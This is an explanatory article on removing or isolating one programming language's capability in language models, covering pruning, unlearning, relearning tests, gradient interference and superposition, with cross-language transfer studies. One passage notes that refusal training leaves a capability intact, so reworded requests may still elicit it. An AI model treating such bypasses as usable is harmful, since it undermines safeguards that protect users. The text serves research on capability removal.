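# Separating one programming language from general coding ability in neural networks

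## What it means to separate a capability from its parent domain

Capability separation is the attempt to remove one ability from a neural network, or confine it to a known part of the network, without changing its other abilities. Most of the work concerns large language models. The ability may be broad, like programming (the parent domain), or a narrower one within it, like programming in Python (a sub-domain). A model that can program in Python can usually program in Java as well, so removing only its ability in Python may also damage its ability in Java.

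Separating a capability from its parent domain matters in practice because some abilities have both good and harmful uses. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons. Programming languages are a convenient stand-in for such cases because code is plentiful, a file's extension usually identifies its language, and a failed experiment does no harm. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, chose to remove coding ability for roughly these reasons.

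### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After the Python fragment `for i in`, a good model assigns much of the probability to `range`. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then changes the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens.

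The quantity that training drives down is the loss, or cross-entropy. Take a text of $n$ tokens, and let $q_k$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that really stood at place $k$, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the logarithms of $1/q_k$:

$$H = \frac{1}{n} \left( \ln\frac{1}{q_1} + \ln\frac{1}{q_2} + \dots + \ln\frac{1}{q_n} \right).$$ *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) glosses the idea as "average surprise". A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Many papers use perplexity instead, which is $\exp(H)$ and reads as a number of choices: at a perplexity of 8 the model is as uncertain as if it were picking among eight equally likely tokens. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) gives two fixed points on the scale. Perplexity is 1 when every correct token gets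 a probability of one, and it equals the size of the vocabulary when the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can add or suppress an ability. It can also bring back an ability that someone has tried to remove, so researchers use it to test whether the removal worked.

### The parts that researchers cut

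Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a long vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. This running total, called the residual stream, therefore carries whatever the model computes, for Python and for everything else.

Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head brings in information from other tokens in the text. For token $i$ it computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each earlier token $j$, multiplies that weight by a vector $V_j$ derived from token $j$, and adds up the results:

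$$Z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} V_j.$$

In code, a head might carry a variable's name from the line that defines it to the line that uses it. Another matrix maps $Z_i$ back into the residual stream. Pochinkov and Schoots treat each coordinate of $Z_i$ as an attention neuron, so they can remove parts of a head instead of the whole head.

The feed-forward block handles one token's vector $z$ at a time:

$$f(z) = W_{OUT} \cdot \sigma(W_{IN} \cdot z + B_{IN}) + B_{OUT}.$$

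Here $\sigma$ is a function that leaves large positive numbers roughly unchanged and maps negative ones to zero or close to it. Each coordinate of the middle stage, $\sigma(W_{IN} \cdot z + B_{IN})$, is a feed-forward neuron. On any input, most of these neurons are near zero, which gives some reason to hope that a few are active only on one kind of text.

To delete a feed-forward neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots set its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights to zero. Researchers call this ablation when they do it to find out what the model can no longer do, and pruning when the removal is permanent. In this field, they usually choose what to prune so that the removal harms one ability more than another. Pochinkov and Schoots did not alter the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, or the dimensions of the residual stream, because they did not want to blacklist particular words or damage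 the model's generality.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that as few as five attention heads out of more than a thousand can be responsible for a model's ability to do mathematics. Ablating those five makes mathematical performance collapse, but the model still answers general-knowledge questions and produces fluent text. Mathematics and general knowledge are separate domains, though, so the result leaves open whether ablation could remove algebra and keep the rest of mathematics.

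### A dataset in place of an ability

Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Pruning algorithms can't work from that definition, so researchers collect text that exemplifies the task. They use a forget set to represent the ability to be removed and a retain set to represent the abilities to be kept. Separability is how far one can lower performance on the forget set without lowering it on the retain set. Some researchers summarize this trade-off as a single separability percentage. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that their method applies only where a dataset neatly captures the capability, and that no such dataset is available for many abilities one might want to remove.

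Python files are easy to collect, but a model that predicts their tokens well does not necessarily write Python that works. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict (brackets, indentation, a variable name that appeared two lines earlier), and one wrong token among the hard ones can break the whole program. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of small transformers that repair faulty code, reports a loss of 0.076 on the evaluation data but not one repair that exactly matched the correct version. A loss of 0.076 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.93 for the right token. At that average loss, the probability of an entire 100-token repair is $e^{-7.6}$, or about one in 2,000. A model can also reach a low loss by copying the faulty input when the fix changes only a few tokens. Exact match is a harsh test, though, because a repair can work and still differ from the reference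 text.

The more direct test is to run the program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems in which an answer counts as correct if it passes its unit tests. The same paper showed that similarity to a reference solution is a poor substitute, because programs that behaved differently from the reference often got higher similarity scores than programs that behaved the same. *MultiPL-E* (2022) translated HumanEval from Python into 18 other languages and scored models by pass@1, roughly the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests. Across 11 languages, the pass@1 of OpenAI's Codex model showed no strong correlation with perplexity scores from an earlier study by Xu and colleagues. Perplexity was highest for JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages in which Codex did best. This comparison is old, and it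 is loose because the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of Codex.

The same gap appears within a single language. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined how evenly the code model OpenCoder spread its probability over possible next tokens, a measure of its uncertainty, while it solved short Python problems. On average, the model was only marginally more uncertain when it wrote failing programs than when it wrote working ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

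Loss can still be a useful measure. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) selected training data for a one-billion-parameter model by how much each sample lowered the loss on validation sets of programming problems and their reference solutions. The selected data improved the model's scores on practical measures such as pass@k. Loss therefore seems most trustworthy when the comparison stays within one model and the text resembles the task. Studies of separation often compare one model before and after a cut, but many measure loss on ordinary GitHub files, which are not posed as problems to solve. Roland and colleagues, who rely on loss throughout, write that it "may not give a complete picture". A rise in loss on Python files could mean that the model no longer writes working Python, or that it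 has lost Python's naming conventions and little else.

### The nesting problem

Code and prose are separate domains that overlap slightly. Code contains comments in English, and about 10% of the Pile, a large text collection that Pochinkov and Schoots used for general text, is code. They removed most of that code by filtering out text labelled as coming from GitHub. After that, the forget set is code, the retain set is everything else, and neither contains the other.

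Python lies inside code. The retain set therefore cannot be code as a whole and has to be code minus Python. The subtraction affects the arithmetic of any result. Let $p$ be Python's share of the tokens in a mixed code dataset. The accuracy of next-token prediction on the whole set is

$$a_{code} = p \cdot a_{Python} + (1-p) \cdot a_{other}.$$

Suppose a perfect method reduces Python accuracy from $a_{Python}$ to zero and doesn't affect any other language. Accuracy on the mixed set still falls by $p \cdot a_{Python}$, where $p$ is Python's share of the set. If that share is a fifth and the model was equally accurate in every language, the method appears to have removed a fifth of the model's general coding ability, even though it removed only Python.

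Pochinkov and Schoots use a Code dataset drawn from GitHub and describe their Python dataset as its Python-only subset. They don't mention removing the Python files from Code, so their figures may understate how separable Python ability is from general coding ability. Roland and colleagues set up their nested case more cleanly by removing Lisp, a relatively rare family of languages, from the general code data and making it a separate dataset.

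A clean retain set fixes the measurement, but removing Python from a network's weights is still far harder than removing Python files from a dataset. Java and Python programs both have loops, function calls and English comments, and the weights that handle these may serve both languages. Two abilities are entangled when they depend on the same weights or features. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a harmful ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

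Separating Python from code can mean removing Python and keeping the other languages, or keeping Python and removing the others. Swapping the forget set and the retain set turns one task into the other, but both tasks must preserve the mechanisms that the languages share, because Java needs them in the first and Python needs them in the second. Keeping only Python requires finding the parts of the network that Python needs, while removing only Python requires finding the parts that nothing else needs, and there may be few of those. After Python is removed, a model may still write clumsy Python using what it retains from Java, which is a failure if the removed sub-domain is hazardous. A model reduced to Python may also still write clumsy Java, but this hardly matters if the aim was a small specialised model.

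### Three standards of success

The weakest standard requires only that the model stop showing the ability, for example by refusing requests for Python programs or answering them with nonsense. Roland and colleagues count refusal training and output filters among the methods that restrict a model's output but leave the underlying capability intact, so a reworded request may still elicit it.

A stricter standard is that the network cannot write Python, however a user phrases the request, after researchers set chosen parts of it to zero (ablation). This requires finding the parts on which the ability depends (localisation). When one part is disabled, another often takes over its function, so Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate which neurons matter after every round of pruning.

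The strictest of the three standards requires that relearning the ability take at least as much training as it would for a model that never saw the data. That comparison model is trained from scratch with all the Python left out, a procedure known as data filtering. The comparison is necessary because any capable model can learn Python from enough examples, so recovering Python proves little by itself. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) describes one measure, the number of passes through the forget set that a model needs to relearn it. If the treated model needs far fewer passes than the filtered model, some of the ability remained. Roland and colleagues instead fix the amount of fine-tuning at 512 sequences, or about half a million tokens, and compare the losses afterwards. They express these losses as a compute ratio, the share of a baseline model's training needed to reach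 the same loss. Because of the cost, Pochinkov and Schoots did not run a relearning test, so their pruning results can be judged only against the two less strict standards.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that a model can stop displaying a capability while its weights still make that capability easy to relearn. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages were almost indistinguishable from the oracle's. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster than the oracle. A network with random starting weights, trained to match the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so the bilingual model's advantage came from the weights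 it had kept.

Relearning tests have their own weakness, since fine-tuning on Python also teaches Python. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem for factual knowledge by fine-tuning models that had undergone unlearning on some of the supposedly removed facts, then testing them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the second group, which they could not have learned from the fine-tuning data.

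The table below applies the three standards to a hypothetical model, using made-up figures for the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Version of the invented model | Python | Python, reworded requests | Python after brief fine-tuning | Java | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 60 | 61 | 55 | 80 |
| A: trained to refuse Python | 2 | 48 | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| B: chosen neurons set to zero | 4 | 5 | 45 | 47 | 79 |
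| C: thorough removal | 5 | 6 | 19 | 53 | 80 |
| Yardstick: never saw Python | 6 | 6 | 18 | 54 | 80 |

Version A meets only the weakest standard, because rewording the prompts restores most of its Python ability. Version B withstands rewording, but brief fine-tuning raises its Python score to 45, compared with 18 for the model never trained on Python. Version C relearns Python no faster than that model, to within a point. The last two columns matter as much as the first three, since a model that produced only noise would also score zero in Python. Testing version B on English alone would show a one-point loss and miss the eight-point loss in Java.

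## Why overlapping training data entangles capabilities

Removing a model's Python ability can damage its Java ability, partly because Python and Java programs have much in common. Training can also put two abilities into the same neurons even when their data don't overlap, and some abilities depend on others that a model has to learn first.

### What a Python file has in common with other text

The following Python function reads a file of user accounts and returns the active ones.

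```python
def load_users(path):
    # Return the users who are still active
    with open(path) as f:
        users = json.load(f)
    active = []
    for user in users:
        if user["active"]:
            active.append(user)
    return active
```

Its content falls roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of content | In this function | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Language-specific syntax | `def`, `with ... as`, the colons, the indentation that marks blocks | In few other languages |
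| Library names | `open`, `json.load`, `append` | Partly elsewhere, often under other names (JavaScript has `JSON.parse` and `push`) |
| General program logic | Start with an empty list, go through the users, test each one, collect the matches, return them | In nearly every language |
| English | The comment, and the words `load`, `users`, `path` and `active` | In code and prose alike |

Python code shares words with English and with other programming languages. `load` is a library name and an English word, and `for`, `if` and `return` are keywords in both Python and Java. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many languages share such keywords because newer languages borrow from older ones. A JavaScript version of the function would replace `def` and `append`, but it could keep the comment, most of the names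 and the order of the steps.

*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) describes a cruder, automatic way to sort code. It strips out operators, punctuation and most keywords, and treats the rest as content words. Ahmed and Devanbu (2021), in *Multilingual training for Software Engineering*, used a similar division to measure how much of the content crosses languages. They took 544 pairs of programs, each pair solving the same problem in Java and Python. They kept only the names that programmers had chosen or called, and split names like `getTextContent` into words. For each pair, they divided the number of words the two programs shared by the number of words in the smaller program's set. The average was 0.32, compared with 0.10 when the two programs solved different problems. The other 14 pairs of languages they tested showed the same pattern. Ordinary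 files on GitHub rarely solve the same problem, so the overlap between two arbitrary files is probably closer to the lower figure.

Ahmed and Devanbu also tested which tokens a model relies on when it writes a short English description of a function. When they replaced every keyword, operator and separator in the Python data with generic placeholders, the score for similarity to the human description fell only from 18.25 to 18.10. When they replaced the names instead, it fell to 11.68. For this task, most of the useful information was in the names, which also appear in code written in other languages. Keywords matter more when a model writes programs, because a program with the wrong keywords doesn't run.

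The overlap is also visible inside the models. Kargaran and colleagues had CodeLlama, a model for code, translate a `for` loop from Java into Rust, and they converted the vectors in its intermediate layers into the tokens those vectors most resembled. These tokens included `range` and `until`, which aren't keywords in Java or Rust but occur in English or in other programming languages.

### How a training step on one language affects another

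The effect of this overlap on training has a simple mathematical form. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the model, $L_A$ for its loss on data $A$ (say, Python files) and $L_B$ for its loss on data $B$ (Java files). The gradient $g_A$ is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which $L_A$ rises as that weight increases. A training step of size $\eta$ on $A$ moves the weights against the gradient:

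$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_A.$$

For a small step, the change in the loss on $B$ is approximately the gradient of that loss times the change in the weights:

$$L_B(\theta') = L_B(\theta) + g_B \cdot (\theta' - \theta) + O(\eta^2).$$

Substituting the first line into the second gives

$$L_B(\theta') - L_B(\theta) = -\eta\, (g_A \cdot g_B) + O(\eta^2).$$

A gradient step on data $A$, such as Python code, changes the loss on data $B$, such as Java code, by about $-\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same expression and notes that $A$ and $B$ can be single samples, tasks or whole datasets. Training on $A$ lowers the loss on $B$ if the inner product is positive (transfer) and raises it if the inner product is negative (interference). The approximation is fairly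 good for a single step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that its relative error on GPT-2 was generally below 10%.

In a toy model with three weights, Python and Java both use the first, only Python uses the second, and only Java uses the third. If the gradients are $g_{Python} = (2, 1, 0)$ and $g_{Java} = (2, 0, 1)$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.01$, a step on Python data alone lowers the Python loss by $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$ and the Java loss by $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$, four fifths as much.

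The same arithmetic applies to removing Python ability. A step in the opposite direction raises the Python loss by 0.05 and the Java loss by 0.04. Subtracting from $g_{Python}$ its component along $g_{Java}$ leaves $(0.4, 1, -0.8)$. A step of the same $\eta$ along this vector doesn't change the Java loss, to first order, but it raises the Python loss by only 0.018. Larger or additional steps could raise the Python loss by the full 0.05, but the neglected terms grow with the square of the step size, so this direction protects Java less reliably.

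The inner product equals the lengths of the two gradients times the cosine of the angle between them. It is therefore large when both losses are sensitive to the weights and the two datasets call for similar changes. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, give a formula that makes this more concrete. For one layer, let $a$ be the vector that enters the layer and $\delta$ the error signal that training sends back to it. The layer's contribution to the inner product is

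$$(\delta_A \cdot \delta_B)\,(a_A \cdot a_B).$$

The effect of a Python training step on Java depends on the similarity of both the activations and the error signals. Near the end of a function that has been collecting results in a list, Python and Java contexts may produce similar activations, and in both languages the right token after `return` is the name of the list. Both similarities are then positive, so the step helps both languages. After the condition of an `if` statement, the activations may again be similar, but Python requires a colon where Java usually has an opening brace. The error signals can then point in opposite directions, and a step on Python makes the brace less probable. Similar code can therefore cause interference as well as transfer until the model has features that distinguish the languages.

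Long training on one kind of data can make interference severe. Ganguli (2026), in *TFGN*, describes an ordinary Llama baseline trained first on prose and then on Python. When given the start of a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence, the model continued with Python import statements. The paper is a single-author preprint promoting an undisclosed architecture, but this observation is about the standard model used for comparison.

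Closely related datasets seem to produce more similar gradients. *Gradient Vaccine* (2020) found that, in a model that translates between human languages, the gradients for English-to-French were always more similar to those for English-to-Spanish than to those for English-to-Hindi in the same layer. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, the squared distance between the average gradients on two datasets equals a statistical measure of the distance between the datasets. The paper names code and natural language as an easy pair to separate.

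However, the size of the effect can't be judged from the text alone. *GradientSpace* (2025) reports that, across 500 sentence pairs in Llama 2 7B, embedding similarity was a poor predictor of gradient similarity. Counting the tokens that Python and Java share would presumably be no better.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update using earlier gradients. Under Adam, the relevant quantity is the inner product of $g_B$ with the actual update. Ding and colleagues found that estimates based on plain gradients correlated only weakly with the true contributions of training samples under Adam, though they give a correlation of about 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another, so the error may depend heavily on the setting. The basic reasoning still holds, because a step affects Java whenever it moves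 weights that the Java loss is sensitive to.

### Why the abilities don't settle into separate neurons

A network could in principle keep Python-specific syntax in one set of neurons and Java-specific syntax in another, but ordinary training does not favour this separation. The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so two networks with identical outputs have identical losses, even if they arrange the computation differently inside. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) make this point in *On the creation of narrow AI* about networks trained without an explicit penalty on how the weights are arranged. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes adding a term to the training objective, absent from standard pretraining, that favours shared weights where gradients agree and separate weights where they conflict.

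Mixing can also let a network represent more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is Python" or "this variable is a list", and researchers usually think of it as a direction in the space of neuron activations. With $d$ neurons, only $d$ directions can be at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains it, networks fit in more features by using directions that are almost at right angles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions under which this works. The features must be sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, and the network must tolerate some interference between them.

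Here is the smallest useful case, with three features in two neurons, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{Python} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{Java} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{French} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The inner product of the activations with a feature's direction gives the value for that feature. If only Python is active, this value is 1 for Python and $-0.5$ for each of the other two features. Setting negative values to zero removes the error, so two neurons can represent three features as long as only one is active at a time.

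In this network, ablating a single neuron can't remove Java without affecting Python or French. Setting the first neuron to zero deletes Python, but it also lowers the readings for Java and French, when each is active, from 1 to 0.75. Setting the second to zero leaves Python intact but reduces both Java and French to $(-0.5, 0)$, so nothing downstream can distinguish them. The network still represents each language as a distinct direction, but these directions don't all line up with individual neurons.

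A Python file seldom contains Java, so Python-specific and Java-specific features are rarely active together and can share neurons through superposition with little interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. This makes a single language harder to remove, because the features specific to it are rarer than the logic it shares with other languages and are therefore more likely to be in superposition.

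Superposition in large language models is still partly a conjecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied it in small artificial networks, cites polysemantic neurons (neurons that respond to several unrelated things) as support, and describes neurons in the first feed-forward layer of transformers as extremely polysemantic. It presents the basic phenomenon as likely to carry over to real networks, but the geometry, such as the triangle above, as much less certain. Michaud and colleagues mention other possible causes of polysemantic neurons, including that some architectures don't favour any particular set of axes. These causes would affect pruning in much the same way as superposition.

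Measurements on code models are consistent with this. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, examined Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder for neurons that stayed active across many prompts containing the same construct, such as a loop, in Python and in Rust. One model had neurons common to both languages for six of the seven matched constructs, and the other had them for all seven. DeepSeek-Coder shared nearly twice as much between the languages as Qwen2.5-Coder did. The method is coarse and two models are a small sample, but the difference suggests that the degree of entanglement depends on the model as well as the pair of languages.

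### Skills that depend on other skills

Some abilities may be hard to separate because one is a component of the other. Writing a working sort function requires loops and comparisons, so removing the ability to write those also removes the ability to write the sort function. Michaud and colleagues studied this dependence using compositional multitask sparse parity, an artificial task in which they could specify exactly which skill uses which.

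The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In this task, the input is a string of control bits followed by task bits, and each control bit has its own small set of task bits. When one control bit is on, the subtask is atomic, and the correct answer is the parity of that control bit's set. When several are on, the subtask is composite, and the answer is the parity of all their sets combined. For example, if the first set contains the bits 1 and 0 and the second contains 1 and 1, the atomic answers are 1 and 0, and the composite answer is the parity of those two answers, which is 1. A network that can solve the atomic subtasks therefore has most of what it needs to solve the composite one, but it has to discover which task bits belong to which control bit.

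The main experiment used 4 control bits and 64 task bits, with 4 task bits in each set. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, which differed only in their random seed, on equal numbers of samples from the four atomic subtasks and the composite of all four. Of these, 27 learned the composite subtask within two billion samples, typically in fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite subtask alone, and none learned it within the same limit.

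The composite answer depends on 16 of the 64 task bits, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64. Finding some of the right bits doesn't help, since even the parity of 15 of them is uncorrelated with the answer. An atomic subtask involves only 4 bits, which leaves about 635,000 possibilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four atomic parities and the second combines them. Consistent with this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite subtask, and more slowly. Widening that layer to match the deeper network's number of weights didn't help, as only 16 of 40 then learned the subtask.

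If programming has a similar structure, training on a narrow dataset may be a poor way to produce a narrow model. A network might learn advanced Python more easily from a mixture that includes simpler material in other languages than from advanced Python alone.

### Two skill trees in one network

In a second experiment, Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network keeps unrelated skills apart. They trained networks on six atomic subtasks and two composites, one built from subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and the other from 3, 4 and 5. Both skill trees required computing parity, but they used separate control bits and task bits, so the bits that determined the answer in one tree were irrelevant to the other.

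The researchers tried to keep the first composite while removing the second. They set each neuron to zero in turn, measured how much this changed the loss on the first composite, and pruned the neurons with the smallest effect. Accuracy on the first composite quickly fell, so they trained the pruned network for another 1,000 steps. That is too few to learn the composite from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

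Even when a network was pruned of as many neurons as possible while still recovering 98% accuracy on the first composite, a little training often restored some ability on the second. Some neurons mattered to subtasks in both trees. The outcome varied greatly with the random seed and the width of the network, and in some networks the same procedure permanently removed the second tree. A single pruning experiment, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore weak evidence about whether two abilities can be separated in general. Michaud and colleagues found a similar lack of localisation when they pruned a Llama model on Python files.

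They could untangle the trees with further training under a group-lasso penalty. For each neuron $g$, take all its incoming and outgoing weights and its bias, and compute the length of that vector. The penalty is the sum of these lengths over all neurons:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

This penalty is larger when a computation is spread over many neurons. Weights whose squares sum to 25 incur a penalty of 5 if they all belong to one neuron, but 25 if they are divided evenly among 25 neurons. The researchers trained the network for 10,000 steps on the first composite, adding the penalty to the loss with a coefficient of 0.001. Afterwards they could prune more neurons without losing the first composite, and they couldn't recover the second at any level of pruning.

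So a change to the training objective can undo this kind of entanglement. But the penalty shrinks every weight that the first composite doesn't use, so it is better suited to keeping only one ability than to removing only one. The two trees are also an easier case than two programming languages. Python and Java would be more like composites that share an atomic subtask, such as one built from subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and another from 0, 3 and 4. Removing one composite must then leave subtask 0 in place for the other.

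Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need training on a broad collection of text. Parity is an extreme choice because it gives no partial credit, whereas a model that has learned half of Python's syntax already predicts Python better than one that has learned none. A parity of parities is also just a larger parity, so the order of composition doesn't affect the answer. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) introduces a version that instead combines the parities with NAND, a logical operation for which the order does matter. That is closer to how programs work, though still far from natural data.

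### How much separation the overlap allows

A simple example with invented numbers shows how overlap limits removal. Suppose a model's ability in Python is the sum of a shared part worth 0.7, which Java also uses, and a Python-specific part worth 0.3. Its ability in Java is the sum of the same shared 0.7 and a Java-specific 0.3. For code and prose, suppose the shared part is only 0.3 and each specific part is 0.7.

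| What one deletes | Python left | Java left | Code left | Prose left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the specific part of Python, or of code | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Everything that Python, or code, uses | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

Deleting only what is specific to Python leaves most of Python in place, while deleting all of Python also removes 0.7 of Java. Let $s$ be the size of the shared part, and suppose a method deletes the whole specific part and a fraction $x$ of the shared part. Then $s(1-x)$ of the target remains, along with $1 - sx$ of its neighbour. The difference is always $1 - s$, which is 0.3 for Python and Java and 0.7 for code and prose. Even a perfect method can only choose $x$, which doesn't change this difference.

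Real abilities don't add up this neatly. A model without Python's specific syntax might fail every programming test even though its loss on Python files rose only modestly. It would also relearn Python quickly, because it would need to recover only the missing 0.3. A model that trained on Java and never saw Python would also learn Python quickly, because it would have the same shared 0.7. By the strictest standard, then, a method that leaves Python at 0.7 has succeeded. The most direct way to estimate the size of the shared part is to measure how much a model improves in one language when it trains only on another.

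## What training on one programming language does to the others

Including a second programming language in a model's pretraining data usually improves its performance in the first, but training on one language after pretraining often improves only that language.

### Pretraining on two languages

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained small models from scratch on pairs of languages chosen from Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. Every model saw 128 billion tokens. In the baseline runs, the model read 64 billion tokens of a single language twice. In the mixed runs, 64 billion tokens of another language replaced the second reading. The gain for language $i$ from partner $j$ is the resulting drop in loss on held-out code in language $i$:

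$$\Delta(i, j) = L_i(i + i) - L_i(i + j).$$

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order but treats a positive gain as an improvement. The table shows some of the gains as percentages of the baseline loss.

| Tested on | Python added | Java added | JavaScript added | C# added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | baseline | +1.4 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| Java | +6.0 | baseline | +12.6 | +20.6 |
| JavaScript | +5.5 | +3.0 | baseline | +2.4 |
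| C# | +3.8 | +1.9 | +3.1 | baseline |

Six of the seven languages gained from every partner. The exception, Python, gained slightly from Java and lost slightly from the other five, with the largest loss (2.7%) coming from Rust.

The large gains for Java are suspicious. Java's baseline loss was 0.903, the highest of the seven, yet the same paper ranks Java among the most predictable languages. The baseline run may have gone badly, which would inflate every figure in the Java row. C# gained only 1.9% from Java, although the two are closely related. Without Java and Python, the gains ranged from about 1% to 5.5%.

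Yang and colleagues conclude that languages with similar syntax help each other most. JavaScript and TypeScript (JavaScript with type annotations) fit this pattern, with gains of 4.7% and 3.3%. But JavaScript gained more from Python, so similar syntax doesn't fully explain the gains.

A gain of zero in this experiment means that the second language was as useful as a second pass over the first language's data, not that it taught the model nothing. For Python, 64 billion tokens of Rust were almost as good as a second pass over the Python data, but the experiment doesn't show how much that second pass helped. The figures are therefore better for ranking partner languages than for measuring the total ability that two languages share. The researchers also describe their corpus as parallel, with the same programs in Python and in other languages, which probably makes transfer stronger than it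 would be with ordinary repositories.

The order of the data also affects transfer. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues compared random shuffling with a corpus that placed Python programs directly beside their translations. On MultiPL-E, the translated version of HumanEval, pairing raised the share of Java problems that seven-billion-parameter models solved at the first attempt from 14.6% to 32.3%, but lowered the share for Python from 34.2% to 26.2%. Pairing also lowered the loss on translations between languages that the training data never paired directly, such as Java and Go. How much two languages share therefore depends partly on the training run, so a removal method that works on one model may work less well on another.

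### Further training in a single language

Developers usually train a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, an automatic checker runs them against tests, and training makes the successful programs more probable. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition problems from the website Codeforces. They trained in one language at a time, 11 in all, and tested the results in Go, PHP and Ruby.

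Training in the test language consistently improved performance. Training in another language, averaged over the ten alternatives, helped little and sometimes made performance worse, even though the problem statements were in English and didn't depend on the programming language.

Wu and colleagues suggest that models see too few equivalent programs in different languages. A web page may contain the same sentence in English and French, but a code file almost never contains the same program in Python and Ruby. Programmers also use different languages for different jobs, so a Python script for training a language model rarely has a Ruby counterpart.

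To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the Llama base model before the reinforcement learning. They compared three sets of 142,000 solutions to the same 3,111 problems:

- solutions in the source language only
- solutions in eight languages, with each problem solved in only one of them
- solutions in eight languages, with every problem solved in all of them

The third set gave the best transfer to Go, PHP and Ruby, which were in none of the three sets. On languages in the third set, the model trained on it, with reinforcement learning in Python, even outperformed models trained entirely in the test language. So the weak transfer in the first experiment shows that Llama had not learned to reuse programming skills well across languages, not that those skills are inherently tied to one language.

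*Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (2023), an older and broader study, found more favorable results for transfer. It covered up to 41 languages and five tasks, including classification and generation. Fine-tuning a code model on one language and testing it on another worked much better than using the model without fine-tuning. Kotlin was a good language to fine-tune on even though the model had not seen it in pretraining, while Python and C++ were relatively poor ones. Part of the benefit probably came from learning the task itself, such as which labels to give, which would help in any language. The study tested each pair of languages only once.

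Narrow training can also cause forgetting. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) tested models after fine-tuning on a company's code repository. Scores on two tests of reasoning about code fell by 6.5% and 5.8% on average. Translation from C# to Java fell by only 0.7%, and translation from Java to C# improved by 0.5%. Code generation declined more. Forgetting varied by task, and most of it would not have shown up in translation scores alone.

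Developers who want a model to write an uncommon language tend to train it on that language rather than rely on transfer alone. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, used a model to translate code from common languages into rarer ones such as Racket and OCaml, then trained on the translations. *Agnostics* (2025) converts programming tasks into a format that doesn't depend on the language, so that the same reinforcement learning setup can check answers in any language. Both methods reuse problems from common languages.

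### Languages that a model has barely seen

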